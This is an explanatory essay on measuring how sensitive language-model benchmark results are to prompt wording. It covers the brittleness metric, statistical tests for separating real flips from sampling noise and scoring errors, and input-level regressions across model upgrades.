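Suppose a model gets the same 80 of 100 inputs right under every wording, and the other 20 wrong. Each input's success rate is then 1 or 0, so the within-input variance is zero. The total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 comes entirely from differences between inputs, and brittleness is 0.

An erratic model gets each input right under 80% of its wordings. Every input has the same success rate, 0.8, so the inputs don't differ in difficulty. The model's total variance is also 0.16, but all of it is within inputs, so brittleness is 1. Two random wordings of the same input give different results 32% of the time.

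The split also helps an evaluator decide whether to add more questions or more wordings. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses a similar decomposition for repeated answers to the same question, and points out that averaging over answers reduces only the variance within questions. The same reasoning applies to wordings drawn independently for each question. With 100 questions and one wording of each, both models' scores have a standard error of 4 points as estimates of their accuracy on questions of this kind. Testing ten wordings of each question cuts the erratic model's standard error to 1.3 points but leaves the steady model's at 4, which only more questions would reduce.

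### What Brittlebench changes

Romanou and colleagues used six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA, TruthfulQA, ARC (school science), MathQA (mathematics word problems) and LogiQA (logical reasoning). They also ran two models on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The main results cover eight models: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, and six open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) from the Llama and Qwen families.

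The changes fall into four groups:

- Word-level changes include typos, extra spaces, split or merged words, and missing function words such as "the".
- Padding puts spaces, quotation marks or new lines at the beginning and end of the prompt.
- Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional appeal.
- Paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, change the vocabulary, the sentence structure, or anything that keeps the meaning.

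A change counted as harmless if it left the correct answer the same and removed nothing needed to find it. A language model checked 100 examples for each combination of benchmark and change. Three experts also checked 35 examples per combination for the four riskiest changes, which were typos, missing words, merged words and split words. In these checks, 99.8% of the examples kept all the crucial information. This supports using the original answer key for the changed questions, but a question can keep all its information and still become harder to read.

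The check is least reassuring for HumanEval, where word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8%. HumanEval prompts contain code, which a stray space or merged word may damage. On GSM8K, padding cut Qwen's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while augmentation raised Llama's from 53.8% to 65.6%.

### Drops and rankings

The table shows some of the multiple-choice results. Each figure is the drop in points caused by the most harmful change in the group, averaged over the six benchmarks.

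| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The paper's headline drop of about 21% comes from the largest figure. Putting quotation marks around the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 43.5% to 21.9%, a loss of 21.6 percentage points, or about half of its correct answers. The lower score is roughly what guessing would earn on these benchmarks, so the quotation marks may have stopped the model from answering in the required form, rather than making it slightly worse at each question.

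Paraphrasing barely changed the models' average scores, except for GPT-5's. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may handle natural rewording better, or that GPT-4o's paraphrases made the questions easier by standardising the language. Gains and losses could also have cancelled out, as in the results of Faghih and colleagues.

Combining changes usually lowered performance further. On MMLU, some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by about 45 points, and the order in which Romanou and colleagues applied them affected the results.

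A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, but that figure includes swaps between neighbours that were almost tied. Rank correlations are more informative because they show how much the order changed. A correlation of 1 means an identical order, and one swap of neighbours among six models gives 0.94. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation with the original ranking was 0.91 after adding spaces around punctuation, but only 0.63 after padding with new lines. The mildest changes therefore did little more than swap neighbours, while some padding reshuffled the models considerably. For a buyer choosing between two closely matched models, their order under one prompt format is an unreliable guide.

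### How much of the variance comes from wording

The within-input part made up about half of the total variance in most of the open-weight models, and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. These shares are easier to interpret as flip rates. If a model averages 50% on a task, a brittleness of 0.5 means that two randomly chosen conditions give different results on 25% of the inputs. If it averages 80%, a brittleness of 0.25 means that they give different results on 8%.

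Romanou and colleagues conclude that robustness is "a distinct axis of model behavior" that average performance does not reveal. Their evidence is mixed on the disputed claim that robustness simply follows competence. Size made little difference to robustness among the open-weight models, which counts against the claim, but the more accurate commercial models were also more robust.

Brittleness is a poor measure for comparing models of different accuracy, because it is a share. The following hypothetical models illustrate the problem:

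| Model | Average accuracy | Total variance | Within-input variance | Brittleness | Flips between two random wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 80% | 0.160 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Erratic | 80% | 0.160 | 0.160 | 1 | 32% |
| Nearly perfect, with scattered failures | 99% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1 | 2% |
| Middling | 60% | 0.240 | 0.120 | 0.5 | 24% |
| Random guesser, four options | 25% | 0.188 | 0.188 | 1 | 38% |

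The nearly perfect model gets the worst possible brittleness score even though its results almost never change. The middling model gets half that score, but its results flip twelve times as often. An auditor should therefore report the within-input variance or the flip rate, and use brittleness only to describe what kind of failures a model has.

The score also depends on which changes the evaluator includes. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that a harsher set of changes would automatically raise it, so scores are comparable only between models tested on the same set. A single bad format can also raise the score substantially. Suppose the steady model is tested under 15 conditions and is perfectly consistent in 14 of them, but gets everything wrong when quotation marks surround the prompt. Its brittleness rises from 0 to 0.26, about the level of the commercial models. A developer could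 fix that problem by removing the quotation marks, but the brittleness score does not distinguish it from failures scattered across all the conditions, which have no such simple fix.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a fuller decomposition, with separate terms for the question, the prompt variant and the repeated run, along with interactions between them. A format that lowers every score then appears as an effect of the prompt variant. Messing also requires variants to leave the benchmark's own content unchanged, so adding a typo to a question would not count as a variant.

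### One run per condition

Romanou and colleagues ran each model once per condition, so the within-input variance includes any differences between a model's answers to the same prompt from one run to the next, as well as the effects of wording. They therefore describe it as an upper bound on the variance that the wording changes cause. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on benchmarks that use language models as judges, uses three runs because a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor".

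The size of the problem depends largely on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a benchmark about predicting what programs do, without changing the wording. Most of the noise came from differences between answers to the same question at a temperature of 0.8, but from differences between questions at 0.2. The total was similar at both temperatures. A brittleness score at the higher temperature could therefore be large even if wording had no effect on the model's answers.

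*ReasonBENCH* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much variation can remain without rewording. In repeated runs, about a quarter of the variance was unexplained after accounting for the benchmark, the system, the question and the repeat. The total variance includes differences between systems and benchmarks, so this share isn't directly comparable with a brittleness score. But it is large enough to make the commercial models' "more than a quarter" hard to interpret without a baseline from repeated runs with the same wording.

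The concern is smaller for Claude Opus 4.5, because Romanou and colleagues set its temperature to zero. A different concern applies to GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning, as many evaluators do to save computing. They describe the results as a lower bound on its performance under the changes. Paraphrases lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points, compared with 0.4 for Claude, but this and its other large losses may not carry over to a product that lets the model reason for longer.

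### Step-by-step reasoning

Romanou and colleagues tested how reasoning affects Claude Opus 4.5 on prompts with typos, missing function words and extra spaces. Accuracy here is calculated over all the questions together.

| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | Changed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points |

Reasoning improved accuracy in both conditions but reduced the drop by only 0.41 points, or about 15%. With almost 250,000 results, even this small reduction was statistically significant, but it would rarely matter in practice.

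The changes also lowered GPT-5's ratings of the written reasoning by about two points on a 100-point scale, and correct answers tended to come with higher-rated reasoning. Romanou and colleagues infer that reasoning helps mainly when the change leaves it intact. This is plausible, but the correlation doesn't establish it, because a harder question could lower both the quality of the reasoning and the chance of a right answer.

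This small effect doesn't necessarily conflict with the much larger benefit that Zhang and colleagues found for gpt-4.1. They used a different model and different changes, and they measured how much results changed on each question. The 0.41 points is the difference between two average drops, which would be nearly equal if reasoning prevented about as many gains as losses.

### Are MMLU and GPQA saturated?

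Variation within inputs accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while differences between inputs accounted for most of it on the other four multiple-choice benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues interpret the MMLU and GPQA results as a sign of saturation. In their view, many models have reached similar competence on the two benchmarks, so they now differ mainly in how well they handle surface changes.

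The idea behind this is sensible. Once models can answer nearly every question, they consistently fail few of them, and their remaining errors may depend mostly on wording. This is why the nearly perfect model in the table above has a brittleness of 1.

But the benchmark score can't show that models have become alike, because Romanou and colleagues compute both variances separately for each model and then add them up. Suppose one model averages 90% on a benchmark and another averages 40%, and half of each model's variance is within inputs. The benchmark's brittleness is 0.5, although the models are 50 points apart. It would also be 0.5 if both averaged 90%.

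Saturation is an even less likely explanation because of how the variances are summed. A model that averages 95% contributes a total variance of 0.0475, while one that averages 50% contributes 0.25, over five times as much. The benchmark score therefore mostly reflects the models furthest from mastering it.

For GPQA, guessing is at least as plausible an explanation. A model that doesn't know the answer may pick a different option whenever the prompt changes, and a pure guesser has a brittleness of 1. Most models in the study were open-weight models answering very hard science questions with a single letter. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, even the newer gpt-5.5 got only 63.8% of its GPQA questions right without reasoning. ARC's school science questions should be closer to saturation than GPQA's graduate-level ones, yet ARC was among the benchmarks where differences between inputs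 dominated.

MMLU may well be nearer to saturation, at least for the stronger models. To check, we would need each model's average score and the distribution of its success rates on individual questions. Most success rates would be near 1 for every model if the benchmark were saturated, while guessing on four-option questions would put many near 0.25.

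## Telling real sensitivity from sampling noise and scoring errors

When a model gets a question right under one wording and wrong under another, the wording may not be the cause. A flip can be false for three reasons:

- The model's answers vary from run to run, so the result might have changed even if the evaluator had asked the same question twice.
- The model gave an equivalent answer both times, but the scorer accepted one and rejected the other. A scorer that counts matching words, for example, gives "Fifty years" only half marks if the answer key has "50 years".
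- The rewording changed the meaning of the question, so the model was right to answer differently.

More runs reduce sampling noise, but they don't correct a faulty paraphrase or a rigid scorer that rejects a correct answer such as "Fifty years" every time.

### How often an unchanged question flips

Suppose a model gets a question right 80% of the time. If an evaluator asks it twice, the chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, and the chance of the reverse is also 16%. The two runs therefore disagree 32% of the time, even though the model and the question are the same.

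Suppose a rewording really lowers the success rate from 80% to 60%. If each wording is run once, the two results will differ 44% of the time (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6). A flip is only slightly more likely than before, so a single flip is weak evidence that the wording had any effect.

To detect the fall on this one question, the evaluator has to run each wording many times. The usual standard is a 5% two-sided test with 80% power. This means that the test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and detects the real change 80% of the time. For success rates p and q, the number of runs needed per wording is roughly

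n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. For a fall from 80% to 60%, this gives 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80 runs per wording. A set of 500 questions would take 80,000 runs. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take about 290 runs per wording for each question.

Evaluators often try to avoid this by switching off random sampling, so that the model always chooses the most probable next word. This removes most, but not all, of the variation. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg, 2026) explains that parallel processing and low-precision arithmetic can still cause small differences between runs, which matter when two answers are almost equally likely. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports an experiment that ran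 500 requests 50 times each. The exact text differed about 1–7% of the time, depending on the workload, but a language model that compared the answers by meaning rated them equivalent in more than 99% of cases.

Switching off sampling can also hide real changes. If the chance of the right answer falls from 80% to 60%, the right answer is still the most likely one, so the model may give it both before and after the change. Users also cannot set the temperature on some commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and its two successors.

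### Permutation tests

A permutation test asks how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one the evaluator saw. Suppose a model gets a question right in nine of ten runs with the original wording and four of ten with a rewording. If the rewording had no effect, it would not matter which runs carry the label "original" and which carry "reworded". The evaluator can therefore do the following:

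1. Put all 20 results together, which gives 13 right answers and seven wrong ones.
2. Deal them at random into two groups of ten.
3. Record the difference between the groups.
4. Repeat this many times, and find the share of deals in which the difference is at least five.

This share is the p-value. Here it is 0.057, so even a fall from nine right answers to four just misses the usual 5% threshold. With 20 runs of each wording and the same success rates (18 and 8 right answers), the p-value would be 0.002.

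For right-or-wrong results, Fisher's exact test uses a formula to calculate the exact share without shuffling. For other measures, evaluators usually shuffle about 1,000 times. Shuffling works for any measure because the evaluator recalculates it after each shuffle.

The "original" and "reworded" labels must be interchangeable if the rewording has no effect. They would not be if the evaluator ran all the original prompts one week and all the reworded ones the next, and the provider updated the model in between. Running all the prompts in a random order avoids this.

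### Testing hundreds of inputs at once

An evaluator who tests 500 inputs at the 5% level could get up to about 25 false alarms even if the rewording affected none of them. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but with 500 inputs it requires a p-value of 0.0001 or less. With ten runs per wording, only a complete reversal, from ten right answers to none or the other way round, would meet that threshold.

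False-discovery control is less strict. It accepts some false alarms but limits their expected share of all the inputs that the evaluator flags. In the most common method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the evaluator ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit, which is the rank times 0.05 divided by the number of tests. The evaluator then finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and flags that input and every input ranked above it. With five inputs, the calculation could look like this:

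| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

The procedure flags three inputs, compared with four without correction and one with the Bonferroni correction. If the tests are independent, on average at most 5% of the flagged inputs will be false alarms, or two in a list of 40.

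Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, used these tools to compare successive versions of GPT on the same questions. They ran each question 50 times on each model and flagged it if the difference passed Fisher's exact test with Benjamini–Hochberg control at 5% and was at least 20 percentage points. They then shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and repeated the procedure. At least 95% of the shuffles produced no flagged questions. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure already guarantees this when the versions don't differ, so the check mainly confirms that they applied it correctly.

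An input that shows no statistically significant change may still be unstable. Even 50 runs per condition would detect a fall from 80% to 60% only about half the time, and less often after a correction for many tests. Xu and Wu therefore call a question "practically equivalent" only if the 95% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within 20 percentage points of zero. They call the remaining questions inconclusive. Auditors need the same distinction, because otherwise a test with too few runs could make even a sensitive model look robust.

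### What single runs miss

Xu and Wu cite a finding from *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) that single runs missed 42% of the questions whose results had reliably changed between models. The study compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It kept the questions the same, but tests that reword questions also have to separate real changes from noise.

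Each model answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Cacioli then applied the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has changed by more than measurement error would explain. The index divides the change in a score by the standard error of the difference, and a result above 1.96 or below -1.96 counts as a reliable change.

For the two Llama models, 425 questions had reliably changed by this standard. A single run of each model without random sampling showed no change on 179 of them (42%). Of the 329 questions that flipped between the single runs, 83 (25%) had not reliably changed. Those 83 are about 5% of the roughly 1,570 unchanged questions, not 25% of them as the abstract states.

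The exact figure of 42% is doubtful, because the index uses one standard error for all questions. Over half of the questions were always right or always wrong in both Llama models, which makes the standard error small. The resulting threshold is 16.7 points, so a shift of two answers in ten counts as reliable. But if a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of ten runs will differ by at least two answers about 50% of the time, even with no change in the model's accuracy. A threshold of three answers in ten would still produce a false alarm on such a question 26% of the time. The paper also gives two counts of reliably changed questions for the Llama pair, 426 and 591, and the smaller one may reflect a stricter threshold.

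Cacioli's shuffling test does not resolve this. It appears to have swapped each question's ten results as a block, which can reverse the direction of a change but doesn't affect its size. Estimating noise requires shuffling the individual runs, as Xu and Wu did.

The general finding is better supported than the exact number. Xu and Wu used 50 runs per question and a much stricter test, and found that one randomly chosen run from each model showed no flip in 232 of 457 reliable changes.

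Cacioli also suggests that three runs per question are enough, because they give a reliability of 0.90. This means that three runs are good at sorting the 2,000 questions from hard to easy, which is not difficult when the model always gets many of them right and many others wrong. It does not show that three runs can detect a change on a particular question, so it does not contradict the estimate of 80 runs.

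### Comparing long answers by meaning

All these tests need results that are right or wrong. Medical advice or a summary may have no single correct answer, and two runs will almost never produce the same text. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, extend the permutation test to such answers. Their method has four steps:

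1. Sample k answers to the original prompt and k answers to the changed one.
2. Use a separate model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Calculate how similar the original answers are to one another, and how similar they are to the answers from the changed prompt.
3. Measure the distance between these two sets of similarities. Rauba and colleagues mostly use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets have the same distribution. This distance is the effect size.
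4. Pool the 2k answers, shuffle the labels, and repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one. (The formula adds one to both the count and the total, so the p-value is never exactly zero.)

The test has to shuffle the answers rather than the similarities, because each answer contributes to many similarities, so the similarities are not independent. The method needs no answer key or access to the model's probabilities. For testing several changes to the same prompt, Rauba and colleagues suggest applying the Bonferroni correction and sampling more answers to make up for the lost power. By their formula, testing eight changes instead of one takes about 60% more answers.

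They demonstrated the method in three case studies. In one, they put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a healthcare question. They expected four medical roles to make little difference, and four others (a comedian, a robot from the future, a child and a reviewer for a machine-learning conference) to change the answers. No medical role had a significant effect for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, but two of the other roles did for GPT-4 and three did for GPT-3.5.

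Rauba and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that smaller models are less robust. They expected responses to change with non-medical roles but not with medical ones. Gemma-2-9B did the opposite, changing significantly with three medical roles and no non-medical ones. But Llama-3.1-8B fit the expected pattern better than GPT-4 did, changing significantly with three non-medical roles and no medical ones. The reported significance levels appear not to be corrected for the 72 combinations of role and model, so three or four of the significant results could be false alarms.

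In another case study, Rauba and colleagues asked models for advice on preventing heart disease and changed the patient's details in two ways. Control changes, such as a different name, should not affect the advice, while target changes, such as a cholesterol level that moves the patient into another risk group, should. Because the test's sensitivity depends on the chosen significance level, they compared models by how many target changes the test detected at a given rate of false alarms on the controls. Phi-3 did best when they allowed false alarms on 1% of the controls, and Mistral-7B did best when they allowed 5%. This design is especially useful for an audit because a model that ignored the patient's details would look perfectly robust if the auditor tested only control changes.

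The last case study kept the prompt fixed and compared other models' answers with GPT-4's. Only SmolLM and Llama-3.1 differed significantly.

The main weakness of the method is that the verdict depends on the choice of embedding and distance. The appendix repeats the test of roles with other choices:

| Choice | Medical roles with a significant effect | Other roles with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
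| Ada embedding (used in most experiments) | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Jasper, Stella or Kalm embedding | 4 of 4 with each | 4 of 4 with each |
| Jensen–Shannon, Euclidean or Wasserstein distance | 0 of 4 with each | 2 or 3 of 4 |
| Energy distance, in three versions | 4 of 4 with each | 4 of 4 with each |

The finding that medical roles do not change the answers therefore holds under only some choices. The significance results for these roles vary across distance measures, although the paper's summary of its experiments describes the significance results as consistent. The order of the effects is more stable, since the child role caused or tied for the largest shift under every choice in the table.

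A likely explanation is that medical roles do change the answers slightly, and some measures are sensitive enough to detect it. In that case, a significance test can show that the answers changed, but an auditor needs to know whether the change is large enough to matter. The auditor should choose the embedding and distance before seeing the results, and compare the effect with the effects of some changes that are clearly harmless and others that are clearly important.

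Longer prompts also made effects harder to detect, and no role had a significant effect at 800 or 900 tokens. Rauba and colleagues warn that a negative result means only that the test detected no difference in meaning by the chosen measure. The test doesn't measure whether a change made an answer worse. Two treatment plans that differ only in the dose could have almost identical embeddings, and two good plans written in different styles could have very different ones.

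### The case that scoring causes the sensitivity

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest sceptical argument about prompt sensitivity, which is that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from rigid scoring. Models that have learned to follow many kinds of instruction ought to cope with a new template, and a model that gives the right answer in an unexpected form has not failed to understand the question.

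The study tested four open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Of the six benchmarks, ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA-Diamond were multiple-choice. The other three were NarrativeQA (questions about stories), MATH and SimpleQA. Each model answered under 12 templates, without random sampling.

Hua and colleagues then scored the results with a rigid method and with a model as judge. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, without using a written answer. For MATH it extracts the final answer by rule, and for NarrativeQA it counts overlapping words. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is given the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and outputs whether the response matches the correct answer.

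The difference was sometimes very large. With rigid scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, and the standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points with the judge. Two older models showed the same pattern, with Llama-2-7B's standard deviation falling from 14.1 points to 1.8, so the improvement is not due only to newer models being more robust.

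The next table shows how closely the model rankings agreed across templates, where 1 means an identical order. Both scoring methods cover the same models on each benchmark. The last column comes from a separate check in which three students graded one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
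|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | Not available | 0.81 | 88% |

Hua and colleagues also report higher correlations with the judge, such as 0.90 for GPQA-Diamond, but those include three commercial models that the rigid method did not cover. For the four models that both methods covered, the ranking on GPQA-Diamond was still unstable with the judge. A judge is not always necessary. On MATH, the rule-based scorer, which recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, did just as well.

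Their evidence that rigid scoring can greatly exaggerate sensitivity is convincing. But the spread of accuracy and the ranking of models both average over questions before comparing templates, so neither can detect flips that offset each other. The last column does show these flips, and it is evidence against their broader conclusion. About 80 of the 300 questions (27%) were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. On GPQA-Diamond, this happened for nearly half the questions. People graded these answers and the models ran without random sampling, so neither rigid matching nor random sampling explains the flips.

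Hua and colleagues describe this agreement as high and conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness. That conclusion is reasonable for average scores, but not for individual questions. The 88% for SimpleQA is also less impressive than it looks, because a question that a model always gets wrong counts as consistent. The model tested, GPT-4.1-mini, got only about 16% of SimpleQA questions right in the experiments of Faghih and colleagues.

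### Which findings the argument reaches

The argument applies most directly to studies in which a change could affect the form of the answer. Hua and colleagues cite the work of Chatterjee and colleagues as an example of the older approach. The POSIX index that Chatterjee and colleagues use can rise when a model merely phrases the same answer differently. The argument may also explain the largest drop Romanou and colleagues found, when putting quotation marks around the prompt reduced Llama 3.1 8B's performance to roughly chance.

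This argument does not explain the results of Zhang and colleagues, who left the question unchanged, used a language model to grade every response, and subtracted the noise they estimated from repeated runs. Their design addresses all three sources of false flips. The argument is also a weak objection to the findings of Faghih and colleagues, who graded factual answers with a panel of models and treated equivalent numbers, such as 0.25 and 1/4, as the same. Their results are more vulnerable to the third problem, paraphrases that change the meaning.

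A judge can make mistakes too. When Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, most results hardly changed, but the standard deviation for one of the tested models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, fell from 2.0 points to 0.5. The judge agreed closely with the human graders overall, but less closely on NarrativeQA, where the graders also disagreed more with one another.

Even a small rate of grading errors can inflate the number of flips an evaluator counts. If a judge wrongly grades 2% of answers at random, nearly 4% of stable inputs will appear to flip between two wordings. If the judge makes the same mistake on both answers, the two results still match, so no false flip appears.

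Barrie and colleagues offer a simple way to check whether answer format is the problem. They used GPT-3.5 to label political texts and survey responses, and measured how well the labels agreed across 30 runs of the same prompt and, separately, across reworded prompts. When agreement was low, they discarded every answer that was not in the required format and measured agreement again. Agreement rose sharply for survey responses about the country's most important issue, so malformed answers had caused most of the instability there. Agreement changed little for predicting votes from short voter profiles, because the profiles contained too little information for a stable prediction.

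Discarding malformed answers helps with diagnosis, but an auditor should include them in the final result if a product depends on the format. If another program has to read the model's answer, a correct answer in the wrong form still fails the user, which is why Xu and Wu count unreadable answers as wrong. Reporting scores from both a strict and a tolerant scorer shows how much of the sensitivity comes from format.

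### When the rewording changes the question

Researchers usually check paraphrases with both automatic filters and human review, as Faghih and colleagues did. Their human reviewers agreed with the filters in 92–98% of cases, so a few per cent of the paraphrases may have changed the meaning.

Such errors do little damage to an average and a great deal to a worst-case score. Suppose a perfect model answers every question correctly as worded, but some of the paraphrases ask for something different, so the answer key marks it wrong. If these faulty paraphrases occur at random, the model's scores will be as follows:

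| Share of faulty paraphrases | Average accuracy | Strict accuracy, 5 paraphrases | Strict accuracy, 10 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 2% | 98% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 8% | 92% | 66% | 43% |

If 5% of paraphrases are faulty and each question has ten, a perfect model will appear to fail at least one paraphrase on about 40% of the questions. Random grading errors have the same effect. The real effect is probably smaller, because faulty paraphrases tend to cluster on the questions that are easiest to distort. Some of the human disagreements may also be reviewers' mistakes.

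Some of the GSM8K paraphrases in Faghih and colleagues' study may have changed the mathematical problem. For all 13 models, average accuracy over the paraphrases was 3.3 to 6.4 points lower than on the original wording, and the strongest models lost about as much as the weakest. Majority-vote accuracy changed less for every model. One would expect this pattern if about one paraphrase in twenty had changed the problem, because a few bad versions lower the average but rarely change the majority answer. On TruthfulQA, by contrast, some models gained accuracy and others lost it.

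Rewording may also make mathematics problems slightly harder for every model. Faghih and colleagues report that a stricter check with several judges left their conclusions unchanged, which is some evidence against faulty paraphrases. But in their main results, GPT-4.1 got about 15% of the GSM8K questions right under some wordings and wrong under others. An auditor should check the individual paraphrases before attributing all of these failures to the model.

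Comparing results across models is an easy way to decide which paraphrases to read first. If most models fail on one paraphrase but answer the question correctly in its other wordings, the paraphrase is probably faulty, whereas a failure by only one model is more likely due to the model.

Barrie and colleagues tested this more systematically, using a paraphrasing program with an adjustable temperature. Its paraphrases stay close to the original prompt at low temperatures but become more varied at high ones, where they can change the meaning or stop making sense. If agreement falls only at high temperatures, the paraphrases may be the cause. If it already falls among close rewordings, as it did when GPT-3.5 labelled people's stance towards Trump or the tone of news articles, the labelling itself is probably fragile.

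Stricter filters keep only the paraphrases most like the original. Real users word their prompts less carefully, so Faghih and colleagues regard their own paraphrases as a conservative sample of how people write. An auditor who tests only such paraphrases can be more confident that each flip is real, but may miss failures on the vaguer, messier wording that users type.

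## Audits that found what the average had hidden

Providers of commercial models regularly retire old versions, so companies that build products on them have to upgrade. Before switching, a company usually compares the average scores of the old and new models, but gains on some questions can hide losses on others. Xu and Wu measured these losses. They kept the inputs the same and changed the model, so their study doesn't test robustness to rewording. But an average can hide losses in the same way when the wording changes, and a customer who no longer gets a right answer has the same problem.

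### Upgrades that made some answers worse

Xu and Wu compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 inputs at medium reasoning effort. The inputs were 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from the hard part of Omni-MATH, and 300 prompts from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. Under the rule from the previous section, an input reliably improved or regressed if its success rate over 50 runs rose or fell by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

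| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in score (points) | Inputs reliably improved | Inputs reliably regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
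| | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

All nine comparisons contain both improvements and regressions. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the Omni-MATH score rose by 7.3 points, but the newer model did reliably worse on six of the 100 problems. The IFBench score rose by 1.9 points, while 25 of the 300 prompts regressed. Another 8–25% of the inputs in each comparison were inconclusive, so the real shares could be higher. Raising the threshold from 20 points to 25 reduces the number of regressed Omni-MATH problems in this upgrade from six to three, but every comparison still contains both improvements and regressions.

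Only the input-level results show these regressions. The averages were accurate but incomplete, because GPT-5.5 was better overall on all three benchmarks. A company would misread them only if it took a higher score to mean that nothing got worse.

Changes in a score add up over successive upgrades, but the shares of changed inputs don't. On Omni-MATH, the 7.3-point rise and the 4.1-point fall add up to a 3.2-point gain from GPT-5.4 to Sol. The first upgrade reliably changed the results on 23 problems and the second on 24, but only 15 differ between GPT-5.4 and Sol, so some evidently changed and then changed back. A company that skipped GPT-5.5 would have had fewer surprises on problems like these than one that upgraded twice.

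Most of the 3.9-point fall on IFBench comes from formatting failures. The benchmark's official checker has a strict version and a loose version, which tolerates certain differences in surface formatting. Under loose scoring, Sol is 0.04 points behind GPT-5.5. Out of 15,000 responses from each model, Sol had 585 fewer correct ones than GPT-5.5 under strict scoring, and 581 more that failed on format. The number of responses with the wrong content was nearly the same (4,528 and 4,534). The strict average would therefore mislead a company whose customers read the output themselves.

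Xu and Wu classified individual prompts only under the strict rule, so the 0.04 points could still conceal changes in both directions.

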